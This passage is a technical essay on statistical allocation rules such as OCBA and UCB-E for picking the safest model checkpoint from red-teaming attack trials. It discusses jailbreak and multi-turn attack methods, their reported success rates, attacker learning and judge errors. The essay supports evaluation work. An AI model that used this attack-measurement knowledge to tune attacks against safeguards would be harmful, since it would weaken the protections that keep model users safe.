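For step 2, the chance that N₀ normal observations have an estimated standard deviation below some small value x is at least a constant times x^(N₀ − 1). With x proportional to 1/T, that is a constant times T^(−(N₀ − 1)) for each frozen candidate. There are K − 1 of them among K candidates, and multiplying their chances gives

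probability of wrong selection ≥ C × T^(−(K − 1)(N₀ − 1))

where C is a positive constant that does not depend on T. A power of T eventually exceeds any exponentially shrinking quantity, so the error exponent is zero. Equal allocation has a positive error exponent, and with a large enough budget it must do better.

With attack trials, a rival with at least one success and one failure can't freeze like this, because its variance is well above zero. The leader freezes instead, and this failure is worse. With normal data, freezing becomes rarer as the budget grows, because it requires an ever smaller estimated standard deviation. With attack trials, a clean record gives a standard deviation of exactly zero, and the probability of a clean record depends only on the size of the pilot. In the worked example, the chance of a wrong selection therefore never falls below 16%, however large the budget.

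In attack trials, a run of failed attacks lowers both the estimated success rate and the estimated variance, so the same bad luck can make both misleading. In a normal sample, the average and the estimated variance are statistically independent, so a misleading average does not make a misleadingly small variance more likely.

Wu and Zhou propose a pilot that grows in proportion to the budget, and prove that this restores exponential decay in the probability of error. If every candidate has many pilot runs, its average is already close to the truth before OCBA starts allocating trials, and is unlikely to move far enough afterwards to cause an error. They acknowledge that their guarantee is very loose. For a problem with normally distributed outcomes and the rates and variances of the five checkpoints, it would be uninformative until each checkpoint had more than 18,000 pilot trials.

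Their experiments compared ordinary OCBA, which used ten pilot runs per candidate, to versions that spent 20% of the budget on the pilot. They used six problems with five or ten candidates and budgets from 200 to 4,000 runs, and repeated each test 10,000 times. The versions with the 20% pilot had a higher chance of a correct selection at every budget on all six problems. On two problems, ordinary OCBA needed about three times as many runs to reach a 95% chance as one of the modified versions, which also allocated its runs one at a time.

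In both of those problems, the best candidate was four or five times as noisy as the others. In red-teaming, the best checkpoint is normally the least noisy, so a developer should expect a smaller gain. With a budget of 2,000 trials, a 20% pilot also gives each checkpoint only 80 trials, which leaves a substantial risk of a misplaced clean record (8% in the table of pilot sizes). With 10,000 trials, each checkpoint gets 400 in the pilot, and the risk almost disappears.

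### Why the best split leads to a zero error exponent

Wu and Zhou's result left open whether a better algorithm could learn the best split and keep an exponential rate. Li and Wan (2026), in *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection*, prove that in many settings no algorithm can do both. Their theorem covers every rule that is consistent and tracks the best split. A rule is consistent if its probability of wrong selection goes to zero as the budget grows. It tracks the best split if its observed shares approach the ones Glynn and Juneja derived, whatever the true rates and variances are.

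The table shows when such a rule can have a positive error exponent.

| Outcomes | Two candidates | Three or more, all different | Three or more, with tied rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variances known | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Normal, variances unknown | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Success or failure | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

When outcomes are normal and all candidates differ, the result depends on the variances being unknown. Success-or-failure outcomes have no separate variance to estimate, but the best split still depends on the unknown success rates, and the same result holds.

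The proof compares the real situation, in which A is best, with an imaginary one in which B is best. A consistent rule must nearly always pick B in the imaginary situation. But the trials in the real situation will sometimes look, by luck, as if they came from the imaginary one, and then the rule picks B when it should pick A. How often that happens depends on how much evidence the rule collects to tell the two situations apart. Li and Wan express this as a limit:

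error exponent ≤ the sum, over all candidates, of w_i × KL_i

Here w_i is candidate i's share of the trials in the imaginary situation. KL_i is the KL divergence between its imaginary and real distributions, which measures the average evidence from one trial. If some imaginary situation makes the sum tiny, such luck is not very rare. If the sum can be made arbitrarily small, the error exponent is zero.

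For normal outcomes, Li and Wan construct an imaginary case that changes only B, giving it a better average than A and a very small standard deviation s. The best split in that case gives B very few trials because its outcomes have so little noise. As s shrinks, B's share of the trials falls in proportion to s, while the evidence from each trial grows only as log(1/s). Their product therefore falls towards zero, and the limit on the error exponent falls with it. For example, suppose there are two candidates, each with a real standard deviation of 1, and B's imaginary average is 1 better than its real one. If s is 0.01, B gets about 1% of the trials and each provides 4.6 units of evidence, so the product is 0.046. If s is 0.0001, the product is about 0.0009.

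For attack trials, the imaginary B has an attack success rate close to zero. Each trial provides at most 0.03 units of evidence against the real rate of 3%, since −log(0.97) is 0.03. B's share again goes to zero, at a speed that depends on the formula. In the table, the only other checkpoint is A, with a rate of 2%.

| B's imaginary rate | B's share under the best split | B's share under OCBA |
|---|---|---|
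| 0.1% | 38% | 18% |
| One in a million | 23% | 0.7% |
| One in a trillion | 13% | 0.0007% |

Both splits give B no trials in the limit, and Li and Wan's general condition implies a zero error exponent for both. But when a checkpoint looks very safe, OCBA withdraws trials from it much faster than the best split does. Part of the clean-record problem therefore comes from OCBA's use of the normal approximation for rare successes.

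With three or more candidates, the best one can also get too few trials because its early results were poor. Suppose C and D had the same rate and looked like the top two because of early luck. The optimal split would give them nearly all the trials because they are hard to tell apart, and A, the best candidate, would get too few to correct its low early estimate. This is why tied rivals rule out a positive error exponent even when the variances are known.

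The theorem still applies with smoothing, because the imaginary trials matter less as real ones accumulate, and the smoothed rule ends up following the same shares as before. Smoothing removes the permanent 16% risk of error, which makes the rule consistent, but the probability of wrong selection still falls more slowly than exponentially.

### The budgets at which this matters

A rule with a zero error exponent will eventually do worse than equal allocation, but the exponent doesn't determine when. Wu and Zhou note that this may happen only once the probability of wrong selection is already almost zero, which would explain why OCBA usually beats equal allocation in published tests.

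With five candidates and 20 pilot runs each, Wu and Zhou's lower bound on OCBA's error falls as T^(−76), while equal allocation's error in the worked example falls as e^(−0.21T/1,000). Ignoring the constants, T^(−76) becomes larger only when T passes roughly five and a half million, and by then both are smaller than one in 10^500. The crossover could come earlier, because the bound counts only cases in which every candidate but one freezes, and freezing the best candidate alone would be enough for an error. In Wu and Zhou's ten-candidate experiments, the bound falls as T^(−81), yet OCBA was visibly slow with a few thousand runs. Milder errors in the early estimates probably caused most of that slowness.

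Li and Wan tested OCBA and two other tracking rules on normal problems with two or three candidates and up to 2,400 observations, estimating each error probability from 200,000 repetitions. They measured performance as −log(probability of wrong selection)/T, which approaches the error exponent as the number of observations, T, grows. This measure stayed clearly positive when the variances were known and all the averages differed, but it fell close to zero in every case when the rules had to estimate the same variances, even with two candidates.

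The tests are a poor guide for the developer because each rule started with only two observations per candidate, which makes the initial variance estimates almost useless, and because the problems were very easy. In the case with averages of 1, 0 and −0.5 and a variance of 0.5, equal allocation has an error exponent of 0.167 per observation, about 800 times its exponent in the worked example. By that measure, Li and Wan's smallest budget, 50 observations, corresponds to about 40,000 attack trials.

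So a developer with 2,000 trials can largely ignore the zero error exponent. The misplaced clean record is a much more immediate problem because it can lead to the wrong selection at any budget.

### Allowing for uncertainty in the variance

The plug-in rule treats an estimated variance as exact. The textbook correction is to use a t-distribution instead of a normal distribution when calculating each rival's chance of looking better. The t-distribution has wider tails, which allow for error in the estimated variance. With a variance estimated from 20 observations, the chance of falling more than two standard errors below the average is 3.0%, compared with 2.3% under the normal distribution. With 100 observations it is 2.4%. The correction shrinks quickly as trials accumulate, so it would change OCBA's shares very little after the pilot.

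The t-distribution correction also doesn't help when every attack on a checkpoint has failed. It widens the margin of error by multiplying the estimated standard error by a larger number, but after 20 failed attacks that standard error is zero, so the margin stays at zero. The correction assumes normally distributed outcomes, whose estimated variance is somewhat wrong but practically never zero.

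Du and colleagues account for the uncertainty more thoroughly. They give each candidate's mean and variance a joint probability distribution and update it with the data. Most methods of this type, they point out, plug in an estimate of the variance as if it were the known value. They then look for the budget split that most quickly reduces the remaining uncertainty about which candidate is best.

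This changes how much a single observation counts. When the variance is known, the evidence that a candidate's true average is not some other value x grows with the squared distance between the two, measured in standard deviations. When the variance is unknown, the squared distance is replaced by

log(1 + squared distance)

The logarithm grows much more slowly, because results that seem to rule out x may only mean that the variance is larger than it looks. The optimization is also harder to solve, and the worst-case value of x can jump when the shares change slightly. Du and colleagues still prove that there is exactly one best split, and they give a sequential procedure that learns it without tuning or having to keep testing every candidate.

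Their logarithmic formula gives more trials than the ordinary rule to a candidate that seems to have almost no noise. Suppose two candidates have averages one unit apart and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary rule gives the second about 1% of the trials, while the logarithmic formula gives it about 7%. If its standard deviation is 0.001, the shares are 0.1% and 5%. As the standard deviation s shrinks, the logarithmic formula's share falls only as 1/log(1/s), which cancels the growth in evidence from each trial. The product that Li and Wan drive to zero would therefore stay positive. The Bayesian rule thus avoids the construction in their proof, though this doesn't prove that it has a positive error exponent.

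The formula makes almost no difference in the worked example. The gap between A and B is only 0.07 of A's standard deviation, which squares to 0.005, and the logarithm of 1.005 is also about 0.005. Even for E, the evidence per trial would fall by only about 9%. The method is also designed for normal outcomes, so if no attack has succeeded, the data still contain no variation from which to estimate the variance. For attack trials, the Beta prior is the natural Bayesian counterpart, because uncertainty about the success rate includes uncertainty about the variance.

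### Reserving part of the budget for equal testing

Li and Wan's own remedy is to combine the two approaches. A fraction 1 − λ of the trials follows equal allocation, and the remaining fraction λ follows the estimated best split. They describe two ways to do this:

- The developer runs the equal part first, as a large pilot, and then uses the estimated best split for the rest.
- The developer mixes the two from the start. Before each trial it calculates a target share for every checkpoint, (1 − λ)/k + λ × (its estimated best share), where k is the number of checkpoints. It then tests whichever one is furthest below its target. This version doesn't need to know the total budget in advance.

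One might expect the result to be worse than equal allocation, since the part that tracks the best split has a zero error exponent on its own. Li and Wan prove the opposite. For success-or-failure outcomes and small enough λ, both versions have an error exponent of

[1 + (k/2 − 1)λ] × (the error exponent of equal allocation)

The most likely way to make an error, in which the observed rates of A and B converge, explains the formula. When the rates are this close, the tracking part of the rule gives about half of its trials to each. With the equal part included, each gets (1 − λ)/k + λ/2 of the budget, which is 1/k multiplied by 1 + (k/2 − 1)λ. The developer therefore gets extra evidence on A and B when they are hard to tell apart.

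With five checkpoints, the factor is 1 + 1.5λ. If λ is 0.1, the error exponent rises by 15%, from 0.21 to 0.24 per 1,000 trials. With two checkpoints the factor is 1, which agrees with the earlier finding that no adaptive rule reliably beats equal testing there. The theorem requires λ to be small enough, but the threshold depends on the true rates, so a developer can't check whether 0.1 qualifies.

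Li and Wan tested a much larger λ, using half the budget for the pilot, on the normal problem with averages of 1, 0 and −0.5. With 2,400 observations, the combined rules scored about 0.21 on their measure, compared with 0.17 for equal allocation and 0.22 for the best fixed split, which requires knowing the true values. The combined rules beat equal allocation at every budget of 50 or more. These scores correspond to error probabilities far lower than a developer would care about, but they show that a large equal pilot can keep most of the benefit of concentrating trials.

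If the developer spends half the budget on the pilot, each checkpoint gets 200 trials, which makes a clean record for the wrong checkpoint very unlikely. OCBA would give C, D and E fewer than 200 trials each, so if the pilot identifies the right pair, the remaining 1,000 trials all go to A and B. A would finish with about 620 trials and B with about 780. By the normal approximation, the summed pairwise error would be about 15%, compared with 19% under equal allocation and 20% under OCBA with the true rates. The error is lower than under OCBA with the true rates because the distant rivals get more trials.

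Li and Wan's rules for success-or-failure outcomes also divide trials equally as long as any observed rate is exactly 0 or 100%, because the estimated best split is then undefined. In the worked example, there is a 28% chance that at least one checkpoint still has no successes after 80 trials each, and a 2% chance after 200. If one of the checkpoints were as hard to break as GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, there would be a 30% chance that it still had no successes after 400 trials, in which case the developer would have divided all 2,000 trials equally.

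## Whether attack trials are independent repeats at a fixed rate

OCBA assumes that each checkpoint has a single attack success rate, that this rate stays the same throughout testing, and that no trial affects another. Wang and Zhou (2023) explain in *Data-Driven Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Under Input Uncertainty* that OCBA's statistical validity depends on these assumptions. A factory simulation satisfies them because the program draws customers from the same distribution on every run. Red-teaming often violates them because attackers learn from earlier attempts and reuse their prompts. The mix of attacks and the judge's scores can also be wrong.

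### Attackers who improve with practice

Suppose attackers make 800 attempts on A, and practice steadily raises their success rate from 2% to 4%. They make only 100 attempts on B, too few to learn much, so B still shows its starting rate of 3%. A's average over all its attempts is also 3%, so A no longer looks safer than B, although it started with a lower rate. If the success rate on A instead rose with the square root of the number of attempts, so that most of the learning came early, A's average would be 3.3% and the developer would choose B. But with equal practice on B, attackers might have raised their success rate there to 5%, above the 4% they reached on A.

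The imbalance is smaller when OCBA uses the true rates. It then gives A 799 trials and B 963, so attackers get similar practice on both. The danger is greater when a good checkpoint does badly in the pilot and gets few later trials. Updating the shares helps somewhat, because OCBA moves trials to B as A's observed rate approaches B's. But then attackers start learning how to break B, and the final ranking depends partly on when the budget runs out.

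Attackers can also carry what they learn from one checkpoint to another, especially when the checkpoints come from the same training run. Under OCBA, the leader and its closest rivals then face the most experienced attackers, while most of the data on D and E comes from the pilot. If practice tripled every success rate, attackers would succeed against A 6% of the time, more often than they did against C in the pilot.

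The attacker's ability affects the success rate even without practice. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. An attacking model's average success rose almost linearly with its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A developer that switches to a better attacking model halfway through testing therefore changes the rates it is trying to measure.

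### Unequal search budgets

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attack success depends on how much searching the attacker can do. It tested five published methods for attacking a model over a conversation, using 159 harmful requests. With the large budget, each method kept its original settings and could exchange up to 50 messages with the target. The small budget allowed at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. The table shows the attack success rates for two of the four target models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's smaller Llama-3-8B.

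| Attack method | GPT-5, large budget | GPT-5, small budget | Llama-3-8B, large budget | Llama-3-8B, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 83.7% | 62.9% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 76.6% | 45.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 52.2% | 25.2% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 93.1% | 88.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 61.0% | 57.9% |

GPT-5 is harder to attack than Llama-3-8B in every row when both models face the same budget. But if GPT-5 faced the large budget and Llama-3-8B the small one, GPT-5 would look easier to attack in the first three rows. The results of the last two methods depend much less on the budget, so the size of the distortion varies by method.

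The measured gap between two models can depend on the attack budget, even when both get the same one. With CoA, the gap between these two is 2.6 percentage points with the large budget and 17 with the small one. A large budget can push both rates towards 100% and hide a real difference. The developer therefore has to choose a budget similar to that of the attackers it is worried about.

OCBA changes the number of trials per checkpoint, but the developer can still set the same limit on messages within each trial. The scoring must not make attacks on a checkpoint look more successful just because it gets more trials. Suppose the developer has 50 harmful requests and counts a request as broken if any attempt at it succeeds. Under OCBA's shares, A gets about 16 attempts per request and C gets three or four. At their true rates, attackers would break about 28% of the requests on A and 16% on C,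 so A would look worse only because OCBA tested it more.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in a published comparison that gave one attack method 392 attempts per request and the other method one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The developer can avoid the problem by scoring every attempt separately.

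### Scores that account for effort

Another proposal is to give less credit for successes that take more work. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, give a failed attack a score of zero and a successful one a score of

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

where K is the number of calls to the target model after the first, and N is the maximum allowed. A success on the first call scores 1, one halfway through the allowance scores 0.95, and one at the end scores 0.8. Their reason is that each extra call gives the deployed system another chance to detect the attack.

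The test of the score used three open models and 100 harmful requests. For one method that searches over many steps, the score lowered the success rates from 46–54% to 39–45%. For another, all three rates fell by exactly a fifth, so every success effectively received the maximum penalty and the score could not separate early successes from late ones. The 0.2 penalty is also a choice, and a different value would give different results.

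A developer could use this score to show that one checkpoint takes more effort to break than another. It does not correct for learning between trials, because K counts only the calls within one attack. An attacker who needs one call after practising on 700 earlier trials would get full credit.

### Equal search, then a frozen set of attacks

A better remedy is to separate the search for attacks from the measurement of success rates. The developer could proceed as follows:

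1. Give attackers the same time and number of attempts on each checkpoint, and vary the order so that no checkpoint always faces the most experienced attackers.
2. Take the same number of attacks from the search on each checkpoint and combine them into one set.
3. Freeze the set, so that nobody can change an attack after seeing how it performs.
4. Run attacks drawn at random from the set, and estimate the success rates only from these runs.

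In the last step, no attacker is learning, so each checkpoint has a fixed success rate on the set. OCBA can then divide the runs unequally without giving any checkpoint's attackers more practice. The search still has to be equal across checkpoints, which leaves less of the budget for OCBA to divide. If the search takes half of the 2,000 trials, only 1,000 remain for measurement, and OCBA's formula then gives the weaker checkpoints dangerously few trials.

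The frozen set also tests each checkpoint mostly on attacks developed against the other four. Chouldechova and colleagues call these transfer attacks, as distinct from direct attacks, which an attacker develops against the system under test. For each of the five checkpoints, only about a fifth of the combined set would be direct attacks. Real attackers will mostly develop theirs against the released checkpoint, so the developer should also compare how many attacks were found in the equal search of each checkpoint, although the attackers were still learning during those searches.

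### Repeating a prompt instead of finding a new one

Freezing the attacks keeps the rates fixed but does not make the trials independent. Suppose the developer draws *m* prompts at random and runs each one *r* times on a checkpoint. Let p_j be the probability that prompt *j* succeeds on a single run.

For any one prompt, the fraction of successful runs averages p_j and has variance p_j(1 − p_j)/r. The prompts also differ from one another, which adds Var(p_j), the variance of their success probabilities. Averaging over *m* independent prompts divides the total by *m*:

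variance of the observed rate = Var(p_j)/m + E[p_j(1 − p_j)]/(mr)

Here E is the average over prompts. More repeats shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same decomposition for ordinary benchmarks.

How much this matters depends on how the 2% success rate is spread across prompts. If every prompt works on 2% of its runs, Var(p_j) is zero and repeating a prompt is as informative as trying a new one. If 2% of prompts always work and the rest never do, the second term is zero and repeats add no information. The table gives the standard error of the observed rate, in percentage points, for three ways of using 400 trials.

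| How the 400 trials are used | Every prompt works 2% of the time | 2% of prompts always work |
|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, once each | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 100 prompts, 4 times each | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 40 prompts, 10 times each | 0.7 | 2.2 |

In the bottom right case, there is a 45% chance that none of the 40 prompts work. The checkpoint would then have no successful attacks in 400 trials, which would cause problems for the plug-in rule.

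For a given success rate, OCBA's formula assumes the same variance whether a few prompts always work or every prompt works occasionally. Suppose a few prompts always work on checkpoint A and the rest always fail, while every prompt works 3% of the time on checkpoint B, and the developer runs each prompt ten times. If these are the only two checkpoints, OCBA would give A 45% of the trials. A should get 72%, because ten repeats of a prompt on A provide only as much information as one trial.

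Related prompts have a similar effect even when no two are identical. Miller compared the usual standard error with one that allows for groups of related questions. The corrected standard error was three times as large on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test with each question translated into several languages. In red-teaming, minor variations on one attack would form such a group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this correction because treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error.

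The way success rates vary across prompts can also change with the model's settings. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts on Llama 2 models at different settings of temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. The average success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many prompts that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, while others became less reliable.

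When new prompts cost no more than repeats, the developer should run each prompt once. If experts have to write them, some repetition is sensible. Minimizing the variance for a given total cost gives

r = √[(E[p_j(1 − p_j)]/Var(p_j)) × (cost of a new prompt/cost of a run)]

If the two sources of variance are equal and a new prompt uses 25 times as much of the budget as a run, each prompt should be run five times.

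### Running the same prompts on every checkpoint

Differences between prompts can also work in the developer's favour. If A and B face the same prompts, an unusually effective set raises both observed rates, and much of that bad luck cancels when the developer compares them. For *n* shared prompts, the variance of the difference between the two rates is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the results for A and B on the same prompt. With 400 prompts and a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.10 to 0.62 percentage points. The chance that B looks safer than A falls from 18% to about 5%.

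OCBA with separate prompts has a 9% chance of the same error, so sharing prompts reduces the risk more than changing how trials are divided among checkpoints. OCBA could also be combined with shared prompts by running most of B's prompts on A. The next table compares the options for 2,000 trials. Its last column adds the risks from C, D and E, assuming their results are uncorrelated with A's, so the figures for shared prompts are upper limits.

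| Method | Correlation between A and B | B looks safer than A | Summed pairwise error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, separate prompts | 0 | 18% | 19% |
| OCBA, separate prompts | 0 | 9% | 20% |
| Equal, shared prompts | 0.5 | 10% | 11% |
| Equal, shared prompts | 0.7 | 5% | 6% |
| OCBA, shared prompts | 0.7 | 1.3% | 12% |

Between equal testing and OCBA, equal testing with shared prompts has the lowest total error. OCBA with shared prompts separates A and B better, but it still tests the distant rivals too little. Elimination, which drops the weaker checkpoints partway through, does slightly better than either. If the developer runs 300 shared prompts on all five checkpoints and then 250 more on the best two, the probability of selecting the wrong checkpoint is at most about 5%.

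Fu, Hu and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Under Correlated Sampling*, worked out how OCBA should change when results are correlated. For two candidates, let *c* be the larger standard deviation divided by the smaller. An equal split is best whenever

2ρ ≥ c − 1/c

For A and B, *c* is 1.22, so a correlation of 0.2 is enough to make an equal split best. An extra trial on B without a matching trial on A loses the benefit of cancellation, and that benefit outweighs the small difference in variance. For a pair as different as A and E, no correlation is high enough to make an equal split best.

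With more than two candidates, Fu and colleagues use an approximation that accounts for each rival's correlation with the best. They tested it on ten designs with equal variances, using 500 runs and starting with ten per design. The table shows how often each method chose correctly.

| Correlation | Equal | Ordinary OCBA | OCBA for correlated results |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 75.8% | 81.1% | 81.7% |
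| 0 | 77.8% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| 0.2 | 80.8% | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the new rule tested every design equally, and ordinary OCBA did worse. Ordinary OCBA fell further behind at that correlation when the designs also had different variances, with 82.7% against 95.7%. At a correlation of 0.2, most of the gain still came from concentrating runs on the best designs.

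The value of sharing prompts therefore depends on the correlation. The best available estimate comes from ordinary benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models question by question across many tests. For two models of similar accuracy, the variance of the difference in their scores was usually about the same as the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation near 0.5. Checkpoints from the same run might be more strongly correlated. But if every prompt works equally often, as in the 2% example, no prompt is harder than another, so the correlation is zero and sharing prompts makes no difference.

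Using the same prompts for A and B also makes it more useful to repeat each prompt. The comparison depends on how much the difference between A and B varies from prompt to prompt, which may be small even if some prompts are far more effective than others. In Wang's example of two models trained from the same checkpoint, random variation in their answers contributed about six times as much to the standard error of the difference as the choice of questions did. Averaging each question's results over five successive checkpoints raised the measured difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

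A developer with five checkpoints can analyse all the shared results together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired comparison to more than two models. The analysis must keep each result linked to its prompt, because the correlation can't be calculated from the overall success rates alone.

### An attack mix that may be wrong

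How checkpoints rank can depend on the mix of attacks. Suppose jailbreaks succeed against checkpoint A 1% of the time and prompt injections 6%, while both succeed against checkpoint B 3% of the time. If 80% of attacks are jailbreaks and the rest are prompt injections, A's overall rate is 2% and A is the better choice. If the two types are equally common, A's rate is 3.5% and B is better. Running more trials with the 80% mix makes the developer more confident in A, whether or not that mix is realistic.

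Simulation researchers call this problem input uncertainty. Wang and Zhou study the case in which data about the true mix arrive in batches during testing. Their method keeps a separate average for each combination of candidate and input type, whereas ordinary OCBA would pool results from different mixes. The method weights these averages by the latest estimate of the mix, so when the estimate changes, the developer can reweight the old results instead of discarding them.

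They also derive the best way to divide trials. The developer has to balance trials between the leader and its rivals, as in Glynn and Juneja's analysis, and also among the attack types within each checkpoint. For normally distributed outcomes, each type's share of a checkpoint's trials should be proportional to its weight in the mix multiplied by its standard deviation. In the example, prompt injections make up 20% of attacks but should get 37% of A's trials, because their outcomes vary more than those of jailbreaks.

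More trials cannot remove the uncertainty about the mix of attack types. If the developer estimates the mix from 100 real attacks, 20 of them prompt injections, the standard error of that 20% is four percentage points. A's overall rate then has a standard error of 0.2 points, even if the developer knows A's rate for each type exactly. With 25 real attacks, the standard error doubles to 0.4 points, which is large compared with the one-point gap between A and B.

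Wang and Zhou prove that their method finds the best candidate as both kinds of data accumulate, but they assume that the true mix stays fixed. If attackers are likely to change the mix after release, worst-case scoring may suit the developer better.

### A judge that makes mistakes

The judge that scores the responses adds another source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected observed rate is

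true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

The true positive rate is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognizes, and the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. When attacks rarely succeed, almost every trial could produce a false positive, so even a low false positive rate can greatly inflate the measured success rate.

Suppose the judge recognizes 90% of the successful attacks on both A and B. It wrongly flags 3% of the failed attacks on A and 1% of those on B. The expected observed rates are then

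A: 0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.7%

B: 0.90 × 3% + 0.01 × 97% = 3.7%

The judge has reversed the ranking. With 400 trials on each checkpoint, the developer would choose B over A about 77% of the time, and with 2,000 on each, about 95% of the time.

Even a judge that treats both checkpoints alike makes the comparison harder. If its false positive rate is 5% for both, the expected rates are 6.7% and 7.6%, so the gap shrinks slightly and the variance more than doubles. The developer would need nearly four times as many trials to distinguish A from B equally well.

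A judge's false positive rate can vary with a checkpoint's style. *SARSteer* (2025), a safety study of models that process audio, compared a judge's verdicts with human ones on 500 responses. The judge made 43 false positives and three false negatives. In all 43 cases the model had refused and then added harmless related content, such as an explanation of the danger. If training taught checkpoint A to explain its refusals and checkpoint B to refuse curtly, a judge like this would make A look less safe.

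*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives stronger evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on the model. It compared four automated judges with human verdicts on 6,642 responses to attacks. On plain harmful requests, one judge classified 45% of one model's responses correctly and 58% of another's. The sample included only responses that a different judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most obvious refusals. These figures therefore greatly understate the judges' accuracy over all trials. But when a developer compares low success rates, the result depends on these flagged responses.

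Using several judges is not a complete solution. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, one method's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 71% to 12%, while another's fell only from 24% to 19%. Requiring agreement made the standard stricter, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong.

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the observed rate:

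true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate)/(true positive rate − false positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates these error rates from human-labeled responses and includes their uncertainty in the final interval. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead adjusts the limit when a developer is testing against one. If the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%, a limit of 4% on the true rate becomes 6.5% on the observed rate.

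These corrections take a lot of labelling when the gap is small. If people label 500 failed attacks on each checkpoint and the false positive rate is around 3%, the difference between two estimated false positive rates has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between A and B.

Having people review every response that the judge flags would take less work. With equal testing and a false positive rate of 3%, the judge would flag about 200 of the 2,000 responses. Careful review would remove nearly all the false positives. Some successes would still be missed because the judge didn't flag them, but they matter less for the ranking. B's true rate is one and a half times A's, so the order would reverse only if the share of successes that the judge recognized on B were less than two-thirds of the share it recognized on A.

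### What good test design cannot fix

A developer can prevent many of these problems by freezing the attacks, using each prompt once, running the same prompts on every checkpoint and reviewing the flagged responses. These steps also weaken the case for OCBA's unequal shares, because once the obviously worse checkpoints have been dropped, the remaining ones should usually face the same prompts in equal numbers. The frozen set may also be too small for OCBA's allocation. OCBA assigns 963 trials to B, but if the set contains only 500 prompts, nearly half of those trials would be repeats.

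Resistance to attackers who are still learning is much harder to measure. If one team makes 200 attempts on a checkpoint and builds on its earlier results, the attempts are not independent. The team may find a weakness early and exploit it repeatedly, or miss it. To find out how much of the result was luck, the developer needs several teams to search separately, and each search then counts as roughly one observation. Few developers could afford enough teams per checkpoint for OCBA to make much difference. Even then, attackers after release may have more time, better models and a different mix of attacks.

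## What adaptive testing has achieved in language-model evaluation

Several research groups have tried adaptive testing on real language models, using the results so far to decide which model, prompt or setting to test next. Some found the best of a hundred or more candidates with less than a tenth of the tests in a full evaluation. Most of the scores measured ordinary task performance.

### UCB-E: testing whichever candidate could still be the best

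Zhou and colleagues adapted a method called UCB-E, which gives each candidate an optimistic score:

observed average + √(a/n)

Here n is the number of tests the candidate has had, and a controls the size of the optimism bonus. The method tests the candidate with the highest score on a random question that the candidate has not yet answered, then updates the score. A candidate with few tests has a large bonus, so it can be tested again even if its first results are poor. When the budget runs out, the method picks the candidate with the highest observed average.

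A lower attack success rate is better, so the developer would subtract the bonus and test the checkpoint with the lowest score. The table shows how this rule would divide 2,000 trials with a = 1, the value Zhou and colleagues used, if the observed rates matched the true ones.

| Checkpoint | UCB-E | OCBA | Budget-adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,036 | 799 | 717 |
| B | 593 | 963 | 841 |
| C | 268 | 175 | 291 |
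| D | 81 | 47 | 106 |
| E | 22 | 16 | 45 |

UCB-E's allocation, used as a fixed split, gives a summed pairwise error of about 15%, compared with 19% for equal allocation, 20% for OCBA and 12% for the budget-adaptive rule.

UCB-E also avoids the clean-record problem, because its bonus depends only on the number of trials. If the first 22 attacks on E all failed, E's score would be −21%, below A's −1%, so UCB-E would test E again immediately.

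The theoretical guarantee for UCB-E is too weak to help the developer. It depends on a measure of difficulty, H, which is the sum of 1/gap² over all the rivals. With m candidates and T tests, the probability of a correct choice is at least

1 − 2Tm e^(−(T − m)/18H)

For the five checkpoints, H is about 11,300, and the formula guarantees a 95% chance of success only after about 4.2 million trials. It also requires setting the parameter a from H, which the developer doesn't know.

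The experiments are more encouraging. Zhou and colleagues used stored results from three benchmarks: AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

| Candidates | Number | Questions | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on AlpacaEval | 154 | 805 | 966 |
| The same without GPT-4 Turbo | 153 | 805 | 4,462 |
| Models and settings on PIQA | 103 | 1,000 | 10,273 |
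| Models and settings on GSM8K | 122 | 1,000 | 20,562 |
| Prompts on PIQA | 177 | 1,546 | 66,284 |
| Prompts on GSM8K | 205 | 784 | 107,445 |

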